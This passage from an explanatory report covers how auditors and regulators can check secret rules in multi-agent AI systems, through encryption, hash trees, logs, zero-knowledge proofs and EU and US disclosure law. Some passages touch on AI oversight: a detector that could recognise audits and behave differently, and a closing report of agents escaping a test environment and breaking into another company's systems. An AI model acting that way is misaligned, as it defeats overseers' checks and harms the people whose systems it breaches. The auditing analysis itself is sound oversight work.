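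A two-of-three rule also keeps the operator from blocking an investigation. If the file concerned misconduct by the operator's staff, the auditor and the regulator could open it without the operator, whereas a three-of-three rule would give the operator a veto.

### CONFETTY

*CONFETTY* (Kryston, Marangone and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that combines attribute-based encryption with rules whose enforcement anyone can see. The tool runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy so that no single party can rewrite it. A smart contract, a program stored on the ledger, controls the order of the steps. The confidential data is encrypted and kept in a separate file store, which names each file by a digest of its contents.

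Their example is an X-ray appointment. A patient sends a prescription, the radiology department asks a ward about availability, staff check the patient's vaccination certificate, and an insurer eventually receives the report. A health ministry inspector takes no part in the process but must be able to audit it. The tool works like this:

1. The process owner specifies the steps and a policy for each confidential message. The prescription, for instance, is open to a ministry inspector, or to the patient and the radiology staff of that particular case.
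2. Outside certifiers confirm that the participants have the roles they say they have.
3. When a participant sends a message, CONFETTY encrypts the confidential part under its policy, puts it in the file store and records its location on the blockchain. Public items, such as whether the ward has a free date, go on the blockchain in plain form.
4. The smart contract checks that the step is due and that the sender has the right role, and then activates the next step.
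5. A reader asks for a decryption key, and the blockchain records the request. The same key then opens every message that the reader's attributes allow.

The marketplace could publish the stages of a case in the same way (opened, seller notified, appeal period over, fine imposed) while keeping the evidence encrypted. Anyone could then check that the operator waited for the appeal period to end before fining a seller. They could also see that a case existed, and with only three sellers they might guess whose it was.

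Marcelletti, Marangone and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Confidentiality and Transparency for Blockchain-based Process-Aware Information Systems*, report tests of a prototype with four authorities issuing the keys. The averages for the X-ray process were:

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Configure the process, once | 71 ms |
| Start a case with four participants | 2,689 ms |
| Encrypt one message | 247 ms |
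| Obtain a decryption key, once per set of attributes | 2,695 ms |
| Retrieve and decrypt one message | 169 ms |

These times exclude delays from people and the blockchain, and Ethereum takes about 12 seconds to add a block. Fees for a whole case came to about two US cents on Polygon, a cheap blockchain, at March 2025 prices. That is fast and cheap enough for case files, which people read over days, but it would be too slow for a check that must finish before each price change takes effect.

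The assumptions about trust are a bigger problem than the speed. Marcelletti and colleagues treat the platform as trusted and the users as "honest but curious", meaning that users follow the procedure but may try to read more than they should. The platform receives each confidential message in readable form before encrypting it, and it also generates the readers' keys. A dishonest host could therefore copy messages as they arrive, as the administrator of an ordinary server could. The assumption about users also fails for colluding sellers, who are not merely curious. Marcelletti and colleagues, like Kryston and colleagues, leave spreading these functions over several parties to future work.

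### TRUST

In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) encrypt the reasoning trace, the written steps by which an AI model reaches an answer. A developer may not want any outsider to have the whole trace, since a rival could train a model on it. But checking only the answers isn't enough to catch faulty reasoning. In one of their examples, two models correctly give a heart patient a stroke-risk score of 2. One applies the scoring rules properly. The other infers high blood pressure from a kidney test instead of reading it in the notes, skips a rule about age, and reaches 2 by luck.

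TRUST divides a trace into a graph of steps, with links from each step to the ones that depend on it. Each step gets its own key. An auditor who checks a step receives that key and the keys to the steps directly before it, which provide the context. The encrypted steps go into a distributed file store, and a blockchain records digests, the auditors' assignments and their verdicts. The system also mixes traces from several developers so auditors don't know whose work they are reading. It distributes the keys in shares so a small group can't obtain them all.

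Programs check simple steps such as arithmetic, language models check most of the rest, and human experts check the hardest ones. An audit takes about 7.5 seconds without humans, compared with 5.2 seconds for a single central model, and one to five minutes with human experts. This delay hardly matters when the audit happens after the event.

Huang and colleagues state that colluding auditors can't reconstruct a complete trace if they make up less than a third of the total. But in a single-chain trace of 30 steps with one auditor per step, nine colluding auditors could still read up to 18 steps, because each holds the keys to their own step and the one before it. An auditor who checks a step that draws on ten earlier ones can read 11 steps without colluding. Attribute-based encryption stops readers from combining their attributes to open a file that none of them could open alone, but it doesn't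 stop colluding auditors from sharing the contents of files that each may open.

Dividing the trace can also make the audit worse. An auditor who sees only one step and its inputs can spot an error in that step but may not notice that another step is missing, like the age rule in the medical example. Collusion is also visible only across several price changes, so at least one auditor on the marketplace would need to see every price change in a case, even if others checked only parts of the file.

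### Withdrawing access

Revoking access reliably protects only information the reader has not yet obtained. When an auditor leaves the firm, the operator can stop serving them files and encrypt anything written afterwards with new keys. It can also re-encrypt the old files and delete the earlier versions, in case the auditor kept a key but not the files. These measures cannot erase what the auditor remembers or remove a copy from a private laptop.

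Revoking access is harder when nobody can alter the stored files. Marcelletti and colleagues consider it a strength of CONFETTY that readers keep their keys and that the files survive even if the platform stops working. These same features mean that an inspector who leaves the ministry may still be able to open old files with an old key, since no one can be sure of deleting every copy from a distributed store.

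The operator can prepare for auditors leaving by putting a date in the policy. If the December files require the attributes AUDITOR, CASE-31 and DECEMBER, an auditor who leaves at the end of the month never receives the key for January. Shorter periods leave less exposed, but the issuers must hand out new keys more often.

Late revocation matters more for some fields than for others. The operator can change the detection thresholds whenever someone with access leaves, and probably should. Because it can't replace a customer's medical history or an informant's name, giving fewer people access to such data from the start is better than relying on revocation.

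### Rules that a program has to read

Encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but programs normally need readable data. The marketplace's detector can't compare a 4% price rise with a threshold it has only as ciphertext. CONFETTY avoids this problem by using only public data to determine what happens next, and its developers leave computing on encrypted data to future work. Methods for such computing exist but are generally much slower than ordinary computation.

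The detector's host usually has to be trusted, unless the detector runs on protected hardware, a processor that keeps a program and its data in an area of memory that neither the rest of the machine nor its administrator can read. The processor also signs a statement identifying the program it is running. Key holders can check this statement before they release a key, and release it only to the version of the program they have approved.

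Protected hardware would be more useful for hiding the sellers' costs from the operator than for hiding the thresholds, which the operator already knows because it chose them. A detector with access to wholesale costs could tell a justified joint price rise from a suspicious one, but the sellers may not want the operator's staff to see them, especially if the operator sells goods of its own. On protected hardware, the detector could use the costs and output only whether they explain the rise.

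Everyone then has to trust the maker of the processor and the people who approved the program. Researchers have broken several generations of such hardware, in some cases using physical access to the machine, which the operator has. The hardware also doesn't prevent the results from revealing information, so sellers could still probe for a threshold.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) has a similar limit. In its simulated economy of 50 to 1,000 agents, the agents write rules as smart contracts, software carries them out and humans judge disputes. Each branch gets different information. For example, the rule-makers see how well the software performs but not its internal state, while the human judges see the audit trail and the votes. The public contracts show which service does which task, but Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that checking what happens inside a service would take protected hardware.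 Smart-contract rules about who may request data don't make the data secret, because anyone can read what a public blockchain stores. Confidential entries would have to be encrypted or kept elsewhere.

### Emergencies

Strict access controls can slow the response when something goes wrong. Suppose a faulty data feed makes the detector open cases against all three sellers on a Saturday night, triggering automatic suspensions. The engineer on call needs to act within minutes, but the person who normally grants access to case files is asleep.

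In an emergency, the engineer often needs to act but doesn't need more information. For example, the operator should let the engineer pause all suspensions without reading any case files. If the engineer does need the files, a second person should have to approve access. That person shouldn't report to the engineer, or the approval will mean little. Access should end automatically after a few hours, and the system should immediately send a record of who opened which files, and why, to the auditor, where the operator's staff can't edit it.

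A two-of-three key requires two holders to approve access, so it works at night only if a second holder can be reached. The regulator could give its share to a duty officer, but that adds one more person who might lose or misuse it. Staff may also start using the emergency route because it is quicker. The auditor should notice this fairly soon if it counts the uses each quarter and asks about the ones that were not emergencies.

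### People who may read everything

Encryption cannot control what authorized readers do with the plain text. The auditor on case 31 can photograph the screen, and a competition official can take what he has read to a new job at one of the sellers. Random numbers in the keys stop two readers from pooling their attributes, but a reader who can open the file can still read it aloud to the other.

In CONFETTY, an inspector can open the documents of every case with a single key. The blockchain records the request for the key but not what the inspector reads with it, because reading creates no transaction. The public record might therefore show that an official obtained a key in January, but not that the official went through 400 files in June without any reason to.

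Giving inspectors access case by case, for a stated reason, would be an improvement, and the sample policy already does this for auditors. The operator could also combine encryption with a server that releases encrypted files one at a time and logs each release, so that someone can later ask why an official opened a file. But the log is sensitive. If the operator keeps it, the operator learns which cases the authority is looking into, perhaps including an investigation of the operator. It would be better for a body independent of both to keep the log. Even then, logging mostly helps to catch abuse after it has happened, and it works only if somebody reads the log and the penalties for misuse are serious.

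### What is in use

No published account describes a deployed multi-agent AI system that combines attribute-based policies, independent issuers, threshold keys and protected hardware to limit which of its rules each tier of readers can see. CONFETTY is a working prototype, but its developers have tested it on processes from the research literature, such as the X-ray appointment, and not on AI agents or with real organisations. TRUST deals with AI agents, but it encrypts reasoning rather than rules, and its developers label it version 0.1. OpenAI routinely encrypts instructions between Codex agents, but a single company holds the keys.

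Deployments often fail to meet simpler requirements too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources from 2023 to 2026, concludes that few documented deployments can reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person authorised, and let someone contest it afterwards. Most operators would probably benefit more at first from individual credentials and an access log that their own administrators can't edit than from attribute-based encryption. They could then add separate keys for each case and a two-of-three key for the few most sensitive files, both of which also rely on well-established methods.

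## How can a reader who sees only part check it against the whole?

Keys and access controls decide which files an auditor can open, but not whether those files are the real ones. Suppose the marketplace operator tells a seller that last spring's detection threshold was a suspicion score of 0.70. The seller has four reasons to hesitate:

- The number may not be genuine. The operator may have picked it this morning to justify a fine.
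- Other readers may have received something different, such as 0.80 for a rival.
- The operator may have left something out, such as a rule that exempts a favoured firm.
- The detector may not apply the rule, and may run on some other number altogether.

Cryptography is good at showing that a part is genuine and that all readers have parts of the same original. It is less good at revealing omissions, and it can't by itself show that the running system applies the rules.

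### Commitments and salts

A digest, or hash, is the output of a program called a hash function. The most common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a 32-byte digest. Nobody can work backwards from the digest to the file or find a second file that gives the same digest.

The operator can therefore publish the digest of its threshold in March and the threshold itself in June. A seller then computes the digest of the threshold it has received and compares it with the March digest. If the operator has changed the threshold since March, the digests differ. The March digest is a commitment because it fixes the threshold before anyone else can read it.

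A bare digest would not keep this threshold secret, however. A seller could compute the digests of all 101 possible thresholds in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the operator adds to the threshold before computing the digest:

commitment = H(field name, salt, value)

Here H is the hash function. With a 128-bit salt, the seller would have to try 101 thresholds with each of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts. When the operator discloses the threshold, it also discloses the salt so that the seller can repeat the calculation.

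Each field needs its own salt. If the operator used the same salt for the thresholds and the general description of the signals, a seller allowed to read the description would also receive the salt and could use it to test each of the 101 possible thresholds. The IETF, which develops the internet's technical standards, published a selective disclosure standard in 2025 that requires a new salt for every field and recommends salts of at least 128 bits.

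### A hash tree over the eight fields

The manifest in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated market includes a digest of its whole content, which is useful only to someone who has all of it. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes the same problem with certificates that contain a digest of an agent's full list of tools. Another company can check the digest only if it sees the full list, including tools the agent's owner would rather not reveal.

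A hash tree avoids this by combining digests in pairs. For the marketplace's eight fields, it looks like this:

| Level | Digests |
|---|---|
| Fields | D1, D2, D3, D4, D5, D6, D7, D8 (one salted commitment each) |
| Pairs | D12, D34, D56, D78 |
| Halves | D1234, D5678 |
| Root | One digest for the whole rule set |

D12 is the digest of D1 and D2 together, and so on up to the root, which the operator signs and publishes. To disclose field 6, the detection thresholds, the operator sends the auditor the thresholds, their salt and three further digests: D5, D78 and D1234. The auditor then takes four steps:

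1. It computes D6 from the field's name, the salt and the thresholds.
2. It combines D5 with D6 to get D56.
3. It combines D56 with D78 to get D5678.
4. It combines D1234 with D5678 and compares the result with the published root.

The three 32-byte digests total 96 bytes and reveal nothing about the other seven fields. With only eight fields, the operator could just as well publish all eight commitments. The tree is more useful for long records, because doubling the number of entries adds only one digest. A log of 1,024 entries needs ten digests (320 bytes), and a log of a million needs 20.

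If the root matches, the operator committed to these thresholds when it published the root. The tree also gives some protection against omissions, because readers know what they are not seeing if the operator publishes the names of the eight fields. But they cannot use the tree to detect a ninth document that the operator never put in it.

Someone who forwards a disclosure can also remove fields from it. In the IETF's format, a file still verifies after some of its opened fields are removed, unless the sender has signed the exact set. Without that signature, a seller could forward the operator's disclosure to the competition authority and leave out a field that weakens the seller's case.

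Digests can't show that a summary is faithful either. The operator can commit to both the general description of the signals that sellers see and the exact formulas that the auditor sees, but someone with access to both still has to read them and confirm that they agree.

### Logs, and readers who compare them

A root covers the rules as they stood at one moment, but rules change and the case log keeps growing. In an append-only log, each new entry includes the digest of the entry before it. If the operator alters case 12, its digest changes, and so does every digest after it. The latest digest, called the head, therefore depends on every entry in the log.

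The operator could still rewrite the entire log and quickly recompute every digest. Only readers who have kept an earlier head can detect this. An auditor who saved Monday's head can ask on Friday for proof that the current log is Monday's log with new entries added.

The operator might also keep two logs, showing one seller a spring threshold of 0.70 and its rival a spring threshold of 0.80. Each disclosure would verify against the head that came with it. The IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2024), a draft design for public logs of signed statements, calls this equivocation. The finished standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), notes that logs of this general type have already addressed equivocation over digital certificates.

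The two sellers can detect the trick by comparing heads for the same number of entries. If the heads differ, the operator has shown them different logs, and if it signed both heads, they have proof. They exchange only 32 bytes and learn nothing about each other's cases. Zhou notes that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, combined hash trees with "gossip" between readers for this purpose. The operator could also post each head with an independent service where everyone can look it up, so that readers don't have to compare heads with each other.

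Even if the sellers' heads match, the operator could have entered both thresholds in the same log and shown each seller a different entry. To rule this out, the log must have exactly one entry for each version of each field, with the field's name and dates in readable form, and someone has to check for duplicates.

Numbered entries also help reveal omissions. An auditor who receives cases 30 and 32 knows to ask for case 31. A case that the operator never opened leaves no gap in the numbers, but the auditor can search the marketplace's public prices for weeks with three joint rises of at least 4% and check that each of those weeks led to a case. Sellers can do a rougher version of this check once the operator releases the old thresholds.

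### A draft format for AI governance records

Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, combines these methods in a format meant for any organisation that deploys AI. The records go into an append-only register. There are five types:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| AI System Record | A description of one deployed system, with some fields readable and others as salted commitments |
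| Governance Event Record | A change, evaluation, incident, suspension or withdrawal |
| Register Completeness Attestation | A signed statement of what the register covers, how the organisation looks for unregistered systems, and which gaps it knows of |
| Erasure Record | A note that the organisation has destroyed a field's value and salt, leaving a commitment it can no longer open |
| Selective Disclosure Response | Chosen fields of one record, opened for one named reader |

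In Reilly's example, a company registers an assistant that sorts customer-support requests. Anyone can read that the assistant handles personal data and that a human reviews its work. Ten other fields appear only as commitments, including the regions where the data goes and the outside firms that process it. When a customer asks about those two fields, the company sends a selective disclosure response. It contains the two fields' values and salts, the digests that link them to the record's root, the customer's name, an expiry date 90 days away and a signature.

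The customer has to recompute each commitment, follow the digests to the record's root, confirm that this root matches the one in the registered record, and confirm that the record is in the register. Without the last two checks, the customer would know only that somebody had signed a value. Because the signature covers the customer's name, the company can also trace a leaked response to that customer.

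The format requires the organisation to publish a signed head at least daily, and immediately after recording an incident or suspension. The organisation must also submit the heads to an outside timestamping service and an independent archive. If those outside copies are missing, software must not report a record as verified, because the dates would then depend on the organisation's word.

The format gives good evidence that a disclosed field is genuine and that everyone is looking at the same register. For omissions, it can only make the organisation attest that the register is complete. The attestation must state how the organisation searches for unregistered systems. Reilly advises readers to treat "self-declaration only" as weak evidence and to compare the register with other records, such as payments to AI suppliers. The format gives no evidence that a system behaves as its record describes.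 Reilly thinks the most likely failure in practice is that people will mistake a verified register for a well-governed system.

The document is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after at most six months unless its author renews or replaces it. This first version, draft-reilly-aigov-00, is dated 16 August 2026 and expires on 17 February 2027. The "reilly" in its name marks it as one person's submission; drafts adopted by an IETF working group normally have "ietf" there instead. It cites seven other drafts by Reilly, including ones on the outside timestamps and on checking many records at once. A company could use the ideas now, but it would be unwise to rely on other companies' software being able to read the format.

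The register would also need adapting for the marketplace. It covers systems and their lifecycle events, not individual decisions, so it suits the rules better than the case log. Even a register of commitments reveals when events happen. A burst of suspension records would alert every seller to trouble, so Reilly suggests adding entries on a fixed schedule.

### Proving that a secret rule was satisfied

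So far, readers can check a field only by seeing it. A zero-knowledge proof could convince a seller, for example, that an action satisfied the rule whose commitment was published, without revealing the rule.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives a small example of how someone can prove knowledge of a secret without revealing it. The prover's secret is 7. The public value is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23.

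1. The prover picks a random number, 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, 5.
3. The prover calculates 3 + 5 × 7 = 38 and sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 5.
4. The verifier checks that 2⁵ and 8 × 13⁵ leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both leave 9.

The random 3 hides the 7 in the prover's answer. A cheat who doesn't know the secret could prepare an answer to one of the 11 possible challenges, but would usually face a different one. Real systems use numbers so large that this kind of cheating has practically no chance of working. They also derive the challenge from a digest of the earlier messages, so the prover can produce the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later.

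Proofs about thresholds need commitments that support arithmetic. A Pedersen commitment to a number v has the form

C = vG + rH

where G and H are fixed public elements of a mathematical group (this H is not the hash function) and r is random and does the job of a salt. Subtracting one such commitment from another gives a commitment to the difference between the two numbers. Suppose the secret threshold is 70 and a seller's secret score for the week is 64, both in hundredths. The operator has published a commitment to each. It can prove that it was right not to open a case as follows:

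1. The reader's computer subtracts the score's commitment from the threshold's, and then subtracts 1, because a score equal to the threshold would open a case. The result is a commitment to 70 − 64 − 1 = 5, though the reader doesn't learn any of these numbers.
2. The operator proves that the hidden result can be written with seven binary digits, each of them 0 or 1. For 5, they are 0000101.
3. It proves the same of the score, to rule out cheating with a number outside the normal range.

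If the score had been 75, the result would have been −6. The arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so −6 becomes a very large number that doesn't fit in seven digits, and the operator can't produce the proof. Gopalakrishna's system compares a secret amount with a public limit in this way, and the same subtraction also works when the limit is secret.

The operator could also use this method to prove that its committed threshold lies within a published range, such as 0.60 to 0.80, without revealing the number. But the statement being proved can itself reveal information about the threshold. If the seller knows that its score was 0.64, it can infer from a proof that no case was due that the threshold is at least 0.65. A series of such proofs would reveal the number, just as probing does.

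### What the tests measured

Gopalakrishna built a gateway that checks proofs between agents before letting an action through. In the example, one agent tries to place a client's $7.35 million order, and a risk agent must confirm that the order is within a $10 million cap but doesn't need to see the amount. A governance team signs each rule so that a hijacked agent can't register a looser one. Each proof is valid only for one request, one order and one version of the rule.

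All 11 attack experiments and 19 protocol checks produced the intended results. They covered altered proofs, old proofs reused for new orders, unsigned rules and an edited log entry. None of 2,000 random forgery attempts succeeded, though Gopalakrishna describes this as a check on the code, not evidence that the mathematics is secure. The software ran on a test cluster with no real clients.

A more ambitious use is to prove what an AI model computed. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, developed an auditing framework called ZKMLOps. In their example, a bank has to show, without disclosing its model, that its credit scores come from the approved one. The bank commits to the model, a hash tree fixes the approved inputs, and the bank proves that the committed model produced a given score from one of those inputs. They tested the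 framework on two small models, trained on public income and credit data, and on five sizes of an image classifier.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a prototype in which an agent proves that a planned action meets a policy without revealing its private attributes. The paper's measurements come from different computers, so only large differences between them are informative.

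| What the proof covers | Measured by | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 32-bit amount is within a limit | Gopalakrishna | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | 608 bytes |
| An agent's plan meets a policy | Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | 352 ms | 309 ms | 805 bytes |
| A small neural network produced a credit score | Scaramuzza and colleagues | 739 ms | 151 ms | 20.8 KB |
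| An image classifier with 3.5 million parameters produced a result | Scaramuzza and colleagues | 7.8 s | Not given | Not given |

A full check could take about twice the gateway's 6.2 milliseconds, because the time and size match the paper's figures for a single range proof and a comparison with a limit needs two. That would still be fast enough for almost any use. The prototype's times include starting the software for each proof.

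The classifier result gives little idea of how proving time grows with size. All five sizes took about 7.8 seconds because the software padded them to the same length, and each ran only once. Proving is also far slower than running a model. The small credit network runs in about seven millionths of a second, and the proof takes roughly 100,000 times as long. For a language model with 13 billion parameters, according to Gopalakrishna, the best available method takes about 15 minutes to prove each inference.

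*The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025), an early proposal for proving that agents comply with policies, reports a median of 2.79 seconds per proof. This figure is an assumption rather than a measurement, because the simulation drew its proof times from a distribution set to have about that median.

Proving the marketplace detector's decisions takes relatively little computation, because the detector counts price rises and compares the results with thresholds. The operator could probably prove each week's decisions within seconds. If the detector were a large language model that read the agents' messages, proving every decision would be impractical.

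The proof system that Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández used starts from secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps them can forge proofs, so the operator shouldn't generate them alone. Gopalakrishna's system doesn't have this weakness. Rounding can also push a score across a threshold. Scaramuzza and colleagues prove results for a rounded version of the model, with errors of up to one part in a thousand, so a true score of 0.6996 could come out as 0.7002 and open a case.

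### Valid proofs about false data

Suppose the operator removes one of a favoured seller's price rises before the data reaches the detector. The detector finds two joint rises instead of three and correctly opens no case, and the operator produces a valid proof that none was required. The proof is correct for the data the detector received, but that data is false, so the proof establishes nothing about what the seller did.

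Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a more serious limit on such systems than speed. The best remedy depends on where the data comes from. Marketplace prices are public, so the auditor can record them independently, build its own hash tree over them, and accept only proofs that use its root. The operator then can't leave out a price rise without the auditor noticing.

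Private data, such as a seller's wholesale costs, needs a signature from someone with less reason to lie than the seller. A supplier could sign each invoice, and the seller could use the signed invoices to prove that its costs had risen by at least 4%. The signature shows who vouched for the number, but a supplier that wants to keep a customer may sign a false invoice. The seller could also hold back invoices that don't support its claim, so the auditor would need to know how many there should be.

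Gopalakrishna prefers to run the proving program beside the original database, so that the agent never handles the value and can't alter it. Protected hardware could confirm which program read the value, but Gopalakrishna has tested this only with a stand-in for the hardware, and the setup would still need a secure connection to the database. None of these measures corrects errors already in the database.

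### Rules that resist translation

A zero-knowledge proof needs a rule that can be written as arithmetic, such as "The order is at most $10 million." "Agents must set their prices independently" is hard to express this way because independence depends on why the agents chose their prices. Gopalakrishna gives the example of whether a message is appropriate for a client. If a language model makes that judgment, a system can record the model's input and output but can't prove that the judgment was right.

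The operator can prove only that sellers met a measurable substitute for the rule, such as making fewer than three joint price rises of at least 4% in a week. Colluding sellers that kept their joint rises to 3.9% would still meet that test every week, so a valid proof does not show that sellers set prices independently.

Even a rule about numbers can be translated incorrectly. Adapala and Alugubelly warn that an arithmetic error could create a loophole. For example, a number that grows too large could wrap around, causing the program to grant a permission that the rule denies. If the operator left out the last step of the threshold proof above, it could commit to a false score outside the normal range and still pass. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández note more generally that a correct proof is no evidence that the program expresses the intended policy.

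Somebody therefore has to compare the written rule with the program that encodes it. Some proof systems let readers check a proof with only a short key, without seeing the program. This allows the detection formula to stay secret, but those readers can't tell what the program does. The auditor, who is allowed to see both the formula and the code, could confirm that they match and sign the key.

### Checking the system that actually runs

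An operator can prove that one detector has certain properties and then run a different one. Scaramuzza and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover the model the bank committed to, and that a dishonest bank could use another for its customers. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández describe a similar gap between the action a system approves and the one the agent carries out. Circumstances can also change after approval, so that a price rise that was within the rules when the system approved it breaks them by the time the agent posts it.

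One remedy is to require the proof before an agent can act. Gopalakrishna's gateway rejects any order without a valid proof for that exact order. This works only if agents have no other way to place orders. It also suits granting permissions better than detecting violations, because an agent that has broken a rule has no reason to go to the gateway to be fined.

The auditor can also compare the detector on the operator's machines with the committed code. Zhou proposes an automatic version of this check for agents. A program recomputes the digest of an agent's tools whenever the agent requests access, and denies the request if the digest has changed. The comparison is only as reliable as the machine that reports the digest, and on the marketplace the operator owns that machine.

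An auditor can replay past decisions, as the simulated market's manifest allows, without trusting that machine, by running its own copy of the detector and comparing the outcome with the case log. Language models are harder to replay than ordinary programs because they can give different answers to the same input, so a mismatch doesn't prove that someone cheated. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers and found that the least consistent varied 5.8 times as much as the most consistent.

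The auditor may not have time to replay everything, but random spot checks can put a limit on how often the operator departs from its rules. If n randomly chosen decisions all turn out to be correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that the share of wrong ones is at most

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Zhou derives a limit of this form for replays of an agent's work. After 59 clean checks, ε is about 5%, and reducing it to 1% takes 299 clean checks. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching widespread cheating than a single favour. If the operator wrongly spared a seller in one of 200 decisions, 59 checks would have only about a 30% chance of including that decision.

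Spot checks can also reduce the computing time needed for zero-knowledge proofs. Scaramuzza and colleagues tried proving only a random share of a model's outputs and linking the rest in a chain of digests. For their smallest model, proving one in ten outputs cut the average time per output from about 594 to 59 milliseconds. Their figure of 1.5 milliseconds for one in a thousand is much less reliable, because three runs of 300 inputs would produce only about one proof on average. The operator must commit to all its decisions before it learns which ones the auditor will pick, or it could behave well only on those.

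Replays and spot checks start from recorded data. An auditor can test the live detector by feeding it patterns with a known right answer, such as three joint rises just above the threshold, and checking whether it opens a case. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system for language models, Priveri, that mixes test inputs with real ones at random positions. The tests must look like ordinary trading, because a detector that could recognise an audit could behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's software did during emissions tests in the scandal of 2015.

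## What do auditors and regulators get to see today, and is it enough?

Commitments and proofs let a reader check what an operator discloses, but the reader needs a legal right or a contract to make the operator disclose anything. Lawmakers in the EU and some US states have begun to create such rights, which also give different readers access to different information. Almost all of these rights cover one company's model or system rather than rules that several companies share.

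### The EU's documents for three readers

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and power most agents. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as of July 2026, requires the developer of such a model to write one set of documents for the authorities and another for firms that build products on the model. The developer must also publish a summary of the training content. The authorities are national regulators and the Commission's AI Office, and they receive their set only if they ask for it.

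Two annexes give the minimum contents: artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* for the authorities' set and the European Commission's *Annex XII* for the other.

| Information | Authorities, on request | Firms that build on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable use policies, architecture, number of parameters | Yes | Yes | No duty |
| Training data | Type, origin, selection, number of data points, checks for bias | Type, origin, selection | Summary of the content |
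| Design choices and training methods | Yes | No duty | No duty |
| Computing power and energy use | Yes | No duty | No duty |
| Links to outside software, maximum size of inputs | Not on the list | Yes | No duty |
| Tests of the model | Testing process and results; for models with systemic risk, also detailed test methods and attempts to break the safeguards | No duty | No duty |

Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. As on the invented marketplace, the authorities don't automatically see everything that developers see. A firm that builds an agent gets some technical details that the authorities' list omits, because the firm needs them to make its product work.

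Developers can leave trade secrets out of the documents for other firms, but the documents for the authorities may contain them, and the authorities must then keep them confidential. Developers of open-source models don't have to write either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk, but they still have to publish the training summary. If the documents aren't enough, the Act lets the Commission ask for more information and test a model itself.

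The duty of confidentiality comes from Article 78, which has applied since August 2025 according to Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application*. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, and to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers. They must store the data securely and delete it once they no longer need it.

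Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that these terms favour companies, because regulators must meet a high threshold while a company can often block access just by claiming confidentiality. The legal text only partly supports this. It limits what authorities may request, but it gives a company no right to refuse a justified request because the material is secret. A company could still gain time by disputing whether a request is strictly necessary.

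For multi-agent systems, the duty to delete may be the bigger problem, because collusion can develop over years. An authority that closed a case in 2027 and deleted the sellers' records couldn't compare them with the records in a new complaint in 2029. If it had kept digests of the deleted files, it could at least check any copies the sellers produced later.

### Logs and source code

The Act sets stricter duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. Their developers must write technical documentation, and the systems must keep automatic logs throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs are meant to help people spot dangerous situations and major changes, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric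 identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses and on 2 August 2027 for the products. In July 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the Council of the EU (2026), technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time, and keeping the original timetable could have raised companies' costs significantly. Until the new dates, a company that keeps no logs of a high-risk system does not breach Article 12.

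A national authority can see the source code of a high-risk system only as a last resort. Under the rule, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the authority must give reasons for its request and must need the code to assess whether the system complies. It must also have exhausted the checks it can make with the company's own data and documentation, or found them insufficient. The competition authority on the marketplace was in a similar position, because it could read the detector code only on formal demand. The rule protects companies well, but it means the authority has to start with the company's account of the system. If that account is false, the authority may see no reason to look further.

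### What California and New York keep from the public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

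Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. This includes summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its own models, normally sent every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents. The state's public records law doesn't cover either, so a journalist can't obtain them by request. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents.

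A developer may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the full text for five years. The description resembles the list of omissions that an operator could attach to each view. No outsider routinely checks whether the redactions are justified.

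New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since lawmakers amended it in 2026, its rules on publication and redaction have closely followed those in California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days. It also sets up an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

A short reporting deadline is of little use if the law doesn't count an event as an incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This didn't trigger mandatory reporting, because SB 53 defines critical incidents narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

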